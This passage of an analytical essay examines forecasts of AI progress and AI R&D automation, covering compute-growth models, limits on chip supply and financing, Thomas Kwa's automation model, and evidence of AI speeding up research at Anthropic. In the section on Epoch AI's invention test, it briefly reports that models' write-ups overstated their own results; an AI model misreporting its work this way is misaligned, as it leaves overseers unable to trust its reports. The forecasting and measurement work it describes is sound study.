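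The mixture matters most in a long extrapolation. The post estimates that a task that takes a person 100 years would require about 10³⁵ FLOP. Half a million of Nvidia's GB300 chips running near full capacity for a year would provide only 10³¹ FLOP, enough for tasks of about two and a half months. The post concludes that systems capable of 100-year tasks are a very long way off unless a software or hardware breakthrough changes the trend. This conclusion assumes that efficiency improves only when training runs get bigger, and only in the same ratio as before. If researchers can improve methods without larger runs, they would need far less than 10³⁵ FLOP.

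Commenters also objected that METR selects models near the frontier, and that a sample with well-trained models of every size would probably show a closer relationship with compute. They added that reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 lie above the line through the older GPT models, so total compute leaves out how developers divide it between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### Compute as the only input to research

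Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main model because they assume that a shortage of compute holds back progress more than a shortage of people. In an appendix, they add researchers to the model. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing about 1.6× a year, halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

That correction is small only because it assumes that the research workforce keeps growing at the pace of human hiring. With the appendix's values, research labour would have to grow about 6× a year to cancel a halving of compute growth. No company can hire that fast, but growth of that order is conceivable if AI agents can do the work of researchers.

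Whether more research labour could offset a slowdown in compute depends on how well labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, frame this in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. If they can design experiments that use less compute, or choose better ones, they need fewer chips for each discovery. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes the bottleneck objection seriously but finds it unconvincing. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is contestable and that it rules out, by construction, runaway progress from AI improving its own software.

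### A constant relation that has already changed

The model also depends on the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth staying the same after 2025, but that ratio seems to have changed before then. With the paper's values, research compute would have had to grow almost 9× a year to produce METR's 130.8-day horizon doubling time for models released since 2023, but OpenAI's total capacity grew only about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025.

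The mismatch is larger when training compute is the input. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the training compute of most state-of-the-art models grew less than 1.6× a year. Even if experimental compute grew 4× a year, the model would give a doubling time of about 10 months, more than twice what METR measured. Whitfill and colleagues prefer total research compute as the input, partly because the split between training and experiments can shift, but growth in that total doesn't explain the speed-up either.

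If we refit the ratio to the recent data, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 4.3 months to 8.6, a bit slower than METR's original seven-month trend. The relationship is still proportional, but the forecaster has to choose which years to fit, and can't do so from compute data alone. If the recent speed-up came from a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning, the older ratio is the better guide.

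### Feedback from AI research

AI's own contribution to research, which the model excludes, could also speed up progress. METR investigated this at Anthropic over 11 weeks and published its report on 5 November 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share is very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

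If that is right, progress can speed up without any change in the growth of training compute. Faster growth in experimental compute could explain part of the speedup, since METR's statement was about training, but that would be hard to square with AI being responsible for most of it. Taken at face value, a doubling of the pace from AI assistance would roughly offset a halving of compute growth. But slower compute growth could also affect AI assistance, because AI systems doing research run on chips and need chips for their experiments.

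The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The result also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and no lasting change in the trend.

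*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill co-wrote, includes this feedback. It models AI progress as loops in which better AI leads to better research, which leads to better AI. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. A rough calibration suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. So slower compute growth would probably still slow AI progress, but by less than the 2025 model predicts.

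### Will compute growth slow?

Developers might slow down by choice. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown in AI development, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. But demand for chips showed little sign of restraint. Bao and Zhang (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relay a report that OpenAI still considered itself very short of compute that month. The other possible causes of a slowdown are practical.

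#### The length of training runs

Developers have enlarged training runs partly by making them longer, but there is a point at which waiting is better. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date. Starting a month earlier adds a month of computation, but commits the developer to chips and methods that are a month older. Effective compute is then proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

where T is the length of the run and g is the combined logarithmic growth rate of hardware and algorithmic efficiency. This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI uses growth of 1.35× a year for hardware and 3× for algorithms, so g is 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

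The date depends on the disputed rate of efficiency growth. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the best training run would last only about 4.6 months. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra for three to four months, so compute growth from longer runs may be nearly over. But the limit applies only to the final run. A developer that stops lengthening its runs can use the same chips for experiments, so total research compute in Whitfill and colleagues' model need not slow.

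#### The share of the world's chips

Leading developers have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the AI compute in operation, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's compute was growing about 4× a year, while the world's total AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

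Leading AI companies can't indefinitely increase their computing power faster than the world's stock grows. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading companies start with a 20% share and keep growing at 4× a year while the world's stock grows at 3×. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. Growth in the computing power of new chips, now 2.5× a year, shows some signs of slowing further, though Epoch AI says these signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

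In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the doubling time would lengthen from about 7 months to 10 if growth in developers' compute fell to 2.5× a year. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop either, because even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips each year and the chips would keep improving.

#### Build times

Larger projects take longer to build. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors want to see what one stage earns before they fund the next, so longer lead times would delay each later stage. Epoch AI calculated that a trillion-dollar cluster would come around 2035,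 rather than in 2030 as the existing trend implied.

So far, construction has gone faster than that essay suggested. It forecast Meta's Hyperion site for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to match the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. Epoch AI found in June that gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, and that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The essay also assumed that OpenAI's compute stock was growing 2.2× a year. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total.

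Even so, supply is tight. Bao and Zhang quote Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that current supply meets only about 70% of demand. The chipmaker Broadcom, which is building a custom chip for OpenAI, told investors that land, power and finished buildings would determine when its customers' new capacity starts running.

#### Finance

Money doesn't seem to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders have committed nearly $50 billion to infrastructure for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Larger companies back most of the debt. Broadcom guarantees much of the $34.5 billion for chips, and Google supports the leases on the data centres. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed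 portion.

Further ahead, the money for compute growth becomes harder to raise. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Total spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the total, it would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing 4× a year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

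OpenAI's spending plans have grown since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. The company told investors in February 2026 that it would spend around $600 billion on compute, and a July presentation raised the figure to $856 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. If both totals cover 2026 to 2030, and spending rises at a steady rate from $50 billion in 2026, it would grow about 1.45× a year under the February plan and 1.64× under the July one. Chip performance per dollar has been rising 49% a year. If that continues, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.2× a year under the February plan and 2.5× under the July one.

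Even under the larger plan, compute would therefore grow much more slowly than 4× a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the doubling time would be about 10 months under that plan and 12 under the February plan. The plans' totals include the compute that serves users, so research compute could grow more slowly than the totals.

OpenAI also has to find the money. It expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 but still forecasts negative cash flow of $278 billion over the period, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). The $122 billion it raised in March is on track to run out by 2028.

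## A forecast that leaves the time horizon out

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast still depends on METR's time horizon. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to make a forecast without it. His February 2026 METR note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, uses growth in algorithmic efficiency as a direct input to forecast what share of AI research AI will be able to do. His median date for 99% automation is late 2032, though one passage of the note gives mid-2032.

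Kwa's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published the larger model in December 2025. Kwa mostly removed detail, but he left out the time horizon because he thinks it is too poorly defined to rely on as heavily as the larger model does.

### Why the AI Futures Model uses METR's trend

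The AI Futures Model predicts a series of milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary as well, followed by superintelligence. The time horizon matters most for the Automated Coder. The forecasters guess how long a horizon such a system would need, then use METR's trend to estimate the effective compute required to reach it.

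*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* considers several alternatives to extrapolating from benchmarks. It argues that experts disagree too much to defer to. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Revenue is easier to extrapolate. At the time, leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1× annually, which would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But revenue trends change often, and nobody knows what level of revenue would show that AI had matched people. The forecasters think comparisons with the brain have a surprisingly good record, but they now trust benchmarks more. They accepted that benchmark trends sometimes break and that benchmarks are only a proxy for real work, but METR's benchmark was the best they could find for extrapolating to very capable systems.

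Their model lets METR's trend bend down if compute or hiring slows, and up if AI speeds up research. Another parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. According to Kwa, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Forecasts that extrapolate the time horizon depend heavily on whether successive doublings get faster or slower. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026. Suppose an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, which is 10.7 doublings away. If each doubling takes 4 months, models reach that horizon in 43 months, in September 2029. If the first takes 4 months and each later one is 10% shorter, they take 27 months, until May 2028. If each is 10% longer, they take 71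 months, until January 2032. Measurements up to February 2026 can hardly separate these cases, because most of the difference comes from doublings that haven't happened yet.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept the trend despite its flaws, because its forecasters still considered it their best single piece of evidence about coding automation. Recent models had continued the faster trend, so Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

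Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At 4 months per doubling, that change brings the forecast forward by about six months. He took the slope of the forecast from METR's trend, but the end point was a reasonable judgement based on his sense of how useful the model was, not a measurement.

### Kwa's equations

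Kwa's first equation is the S-shaped curve given earlier, in which the automated share of research, f, rises with effective compute, E, at a speed set by v. His second equation describes how efficiency improves. In the symbols used above for Whitfill and colleagues' model, it is

dA/dt ∝ (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β again sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. The main addition to Whitfill and colleagues' version is the first bracket, which accounts for AI's own work speeding up research.

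Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the tasks so quickly that it never delays the human researchers. They divide their time among the remaining tasks, so when a fraction f of the tasks is automated, they work 1/(1 − f) times as fast as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With 37.5% of tasks automated, labour is 1.6 times as productive, and with 99% automated it is 100 times as productive.

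Kwa gives labour a small exponent, α, which limits how much a rise in its productivity increases research output. At the middle of his ranges, α is about 0.21, so a rise in labour productivity from 1.6 to 100 makes research output only 2.4 times as large. Diminishing returns also slow efficiency growth. With β at 0.65, the middle of its range, research output must be about 90 times larger after a thousandfold gain in efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

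Kwa also assumes that efficiency was growing 5× a year in January 2026. In his model, compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029, then gradually slows from 2× a year in 2030 to 1.25× in 2058. The number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Kwa drew his values from other models and from asking around, and says the whole exercise took about 15 hours.

Several of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately cautious. In his model, AI approaches 100% automation but never reaches it, whereas the curve in the AI Futures Model levels off at 105%, so AI can eventually do all the coding. Kwa also leaves out *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. In the AI Futures Model, superhuman taste drives most of the fastest progress. Even without it, in most of Kwa's simulations AI efficiency improves 1,000 to 10 million times by 2035, and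 research output rises 300 to 3,000 times.

### A version with constant growth

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the forecast fits on one line. The S-shaped curve means that the log-odds of automation, ln(f/(1 − f)), rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. So

years = (1/v) × (rise in log-odds) / ln(annual growth of E)

Kwa's range for the automated share in January 2026 is 25% to 50%, with a midpoint of 37.5%. Going from there to 99% raises the log-odds by 5.11. His range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, with a midpoint of 2.85. Multiplying 5.11 by 2.85 gives 14.6, so effective compute has to grow about 2 million-fold. At 13× a year (5 × 2.6), that takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The full model reaches 99% about a year later, mainly because compute growth slows and improvements become harder to find.

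The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Years from January 2026 to 99% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Central values | 5.7 | Autumn 2031 |
| Efficiency grows 2× a year | 8.8 | Late 2034 |
| Efficiency grows 50× a year | 3.0 | Around the start of 2029 |
| 1/v is 1.5 | 3.0 | Around the start of 2029 |
| 1/v is 4.2 | 8.4 | Spring 2034 |
| 25% of research automated at the start | 6.3 | Spring 2032 |
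| 50% of research automated at the start | 5.1 | Early 2031 |
| Compute grows 4× a year | 4.9 | Late 2030 |

Going from 2× to 50×, the ends of Ho's interval for efficiency growth, moves the date by almost six years, and Kwa's range for v moves it by more than five. Changing compute growth from 2.6× a year to the 4× that OpenAI has recently managed moves it by only ten months. Compute is the input that outsiders can measure best, but it is one of the least important to get right in this forecast.

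The forecast also depends on the choice of 99% as the threshold. With the central values, AI reaches 90% automation after 3.0 years and 99.9% after 8.2, so each additional nine adds about two and a half years. Working at a company with 90% of its research automated would already be very different from working at one today.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis varies β and v but uses a single value for current efficiency growth. He finds that slow automation pushes the median past 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than 37 times as much effective compute. A β of 0.9 delays the median only to 2034. From these and other variations, he concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or developers deliberately slow down.

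That seems too confident. In the constant-growth version, if efficiency doubles each year and 1/v is 4.2, 99% automation doesn't arrive until about the start of 2039. Both values come from published ranges, and the delay doesn't assume that progress hits a wall.

### When an error in efficiency cancels out

The six-year spread from efficiency growth is calculated by holding v fixed while changing the growth rate. If the forecaster estimates v from the same history, much of the spread disappears.

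Suppose good surveys had found that 20% of AI research was automated at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, a rise of 0.88 in log-odds. A forecaster who thinks efficiency grew 50× a year would attribute this rise to a huge increase in effective compute, and so conclude that a given increase does little for automation. Another, who thinks efficiency grew 2× a year, would attribute the same rise to a much smaller increase and conclude that compute has a large effect. Both expect the log-odds to rise by another 0.88 next year, so both predict 99% automation in 5.8 years, regardless of how fast they think effective compute grows.

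The forecast needs the time horizon again if growth changes. The last column of this table shows what happens if compute growth falls from 2.6× to 1.5× a year while efficiency keeps growing at its old rate.

| Efficiency growth per year | Years with 1/v fixed at 2.85 | 1/v estimated from the surveys | Years with that 1/v | Years if compute growth also slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8.8 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
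| 5× | 5.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| 50× | 3.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

Even then, the disagreement about efficiency makes a difference of about two years instead of six. The low estimate is affected most because it attributes more of past progress to compute. If efficiency growth also depends on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, all three dates move later.

So the cancellation works well for extrapolating a trend, but only partly for predicting how the trend will respond to a shock. It also doesn't help with the 2.85 that Kwa used, which came from judgement, not from a history of automation. His colleague David Rein would raise the lower end of the range for 1/v from 1.5 to 2.1. In the constant-growth version, that moves the earliest date from about the start of 2029 to early 2030.

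Kwa would like to test his model against past data but thinks this is probably impossible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

### How much research does AI do now?

Kwa's model therefore replaces the benchmark with judgements of how much AI research is automated now and how fast effective compute raises that share. He thinks these can give tighter forecasts than the time horizon because they are closer to what he wants to predict. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that, although public benchmarks show a lot about what AI systems can do, only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much those systems speed up AI development.

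Kwa suggests grading transcripts of real coding sessions, running randomised trials, or asking staff how much AI speeds them up. Repeating such studies would show how fast the share is rising. He also suggests guessing how research tasks are distributed by length and using the time horizon to work out how many of them AI can do, perhaps with a correction for real work. That would be practical, but it would bring the time horizon back into a forecast he had removed it from.

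Leaving out the time horizon also doesn't remove the uncertainty it represented. The AI Futures Model gives a wide range of dates partly because nobody knows whether progress will get easier or harder as AI approaches full automation. Kwa assumes that automation follows a logistic curve, because it is the simplest function that stays between 0 and 1 and because it seems natural for each unit of progress to automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. If the last tasks are much harder to automate than the curve implies, his narrower range of dates is misleading.

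#### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic has published the most direct estimate of the automated share. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

The level is at the low end of Kwa's range for January, but the growth is far faster than any he considered. Going from 1% to 26% in six months raises the log-odds by 3.5, while in the constant-growth version they rise by 0.9 in a year.

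These two facts give very different forecasts. If the log-odds continued to rise at the pace Anthropic observed, Claude would lead 99% of the work by about the middle of 2027. If only the 26% is reliable, and the log-odds rise at the slower pace from there, the date would be late 2032, the same as Kwa's median. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extrapolated a graph Anthropic shared of how its research tasks divide among levels of automation, and got a date of late 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

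There are good reasons not to extrapolate the fast pace. When a share starts below 1%, a small error in the starting value changes the log-odds a lot. If the true share in February was 5%, because the raters overlooked some work that Claude led, the log-odds would have risen by 1.9 instead of 3.5. Staff may also have started handing over whole tasks that spring that Claude could already have done, and a change of habit like that happens only once.

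The level is also disputable. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and a model may not be a good judge of whether Claude or a researcher led a piece of work. A company can raise the share without replacing any human work, for example by having Claude run thousands of cheap experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. The share could also understate automation, because "led" is a strict standard. If a researcher leads a project and Claude does nine-tenths of the work, the project doesn't count towards the 26%, but most of its tasks would count as automated under Kwa's definition.

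Other measures from the same company are much higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company also tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Having Claude write 80% of the code would make labour five times as productive if research consisted only of writing code. Someone still has to decide what code to write, and the rise from 51% to 64% suggests that Claude was getting better at this but was not yet dependable.

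The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In Kwa's equation, 12 times corresponds to 92% automation. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

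The constant-growth version reaches 99% in spring 2029 if it starts from 92% in October 2026, and in late 2032 if it starts from Anthropic's 26%. The two starting figures describe the same company within a few months of each other, so the choice of measure changes the forecast date by more than three years.

#### Epoch AI's test of invention

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one devised by people. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the human method before. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

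This is better evidence than a poll in one respect, because Epoch AI measured what the models produced. It also weakens the case for using models to rate automation, since the models' write-ups overstated their results. Rating someone else's project differs from describing one's own, but the finding is a reason to check Anthropic's 26% against human ratings.

The test probably underestimates the automated share, though. It uses one problem, and Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded. Most research ideas fail, and most researchers would not invent a method that good on demand with a budget of a few thousand dollars. The models also worked alone, while researchers at AI companies mostly use AI as an assistant. A company could have automated three-quarters of its research tasks and still depend on people for the few ideas that matter most. In that case, the test would measure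 the bottleneck accurately but provide little information about f.

The results for the newer models are hard to interpret because a model trained on descriptions of a method may reconstruct it from memory. Researchers can't tell from a test of invention whether the model recalled the method or worked it out. For each generation of models, Epoch AI will need a new method that people invented and published too late to be in the training data.

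### Working backwards from the speed of progress

Forecasters can also estimate how much faster AI research is going without counting tasks. Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, about 80% of it due to AI, and conclude that AI speeds up progress at the company by a factor of about 1.7.

That is far more than Kwa's model predicts. In the constant-growth version, automation reaches about 56% by November 2026, which makes labour 2.3 times as productive. With α at 0.21, research output is then only about 1.2 times what it would be without AI. Reaching 1.7 times would require 92% automation, which would make labour 12 times as productive. Even at the top of Kwa's range for α, it would require 78% automation.

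The 12 matches what Anthropic's staff reported, but probably by coincidence, given how crude the polls are and how much the answer depends on α. Still, the calculation leaves only a few possibilities. AI may already be doing much more of the research at Anthropic than Kwa guessed, or it may help in ways his equation omits, such as choosing experiments that need less compute. The estimate of 1.7 may also be too high.

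The last of these has some support. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration to 1.4, it makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. That still implies 73% automation at the middle value of α.

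Kwa's model was not the only one that would have given this result a low probability. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts, and even the most aggressive one gave a speed-up of 1.7 by November under a 4% chance. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

The AI Futures Project has since moved closer to Kwa's position. Its November update still runs the full model, but its simpler extrapolations use research taste, staff estimates of their own speed-up and the share of tasks automated. These put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters also kept only the runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, and got a median of February 2027. When they also required a factor of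 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because the acceleration had to be more gradual. All of them now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, including Lifland, whose median had been around 2030.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also says that small changes in an estimate of acceleration can dramatically change the dates. Kwa's constant-growth version has no acceleration, so it can't show this effect. In a model with feedback, one new measurement of the current speed-up can move the forecast by years, as it did here.

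Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking that measurement, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's Ajeya Cotra called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The same article quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

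Access to the private data doesn't resolve every question either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The speed-up is also a benchmark result. If Anthropic's index overstates it, any automated share a forecaster calculates from the 1.7 figure will also be too high.
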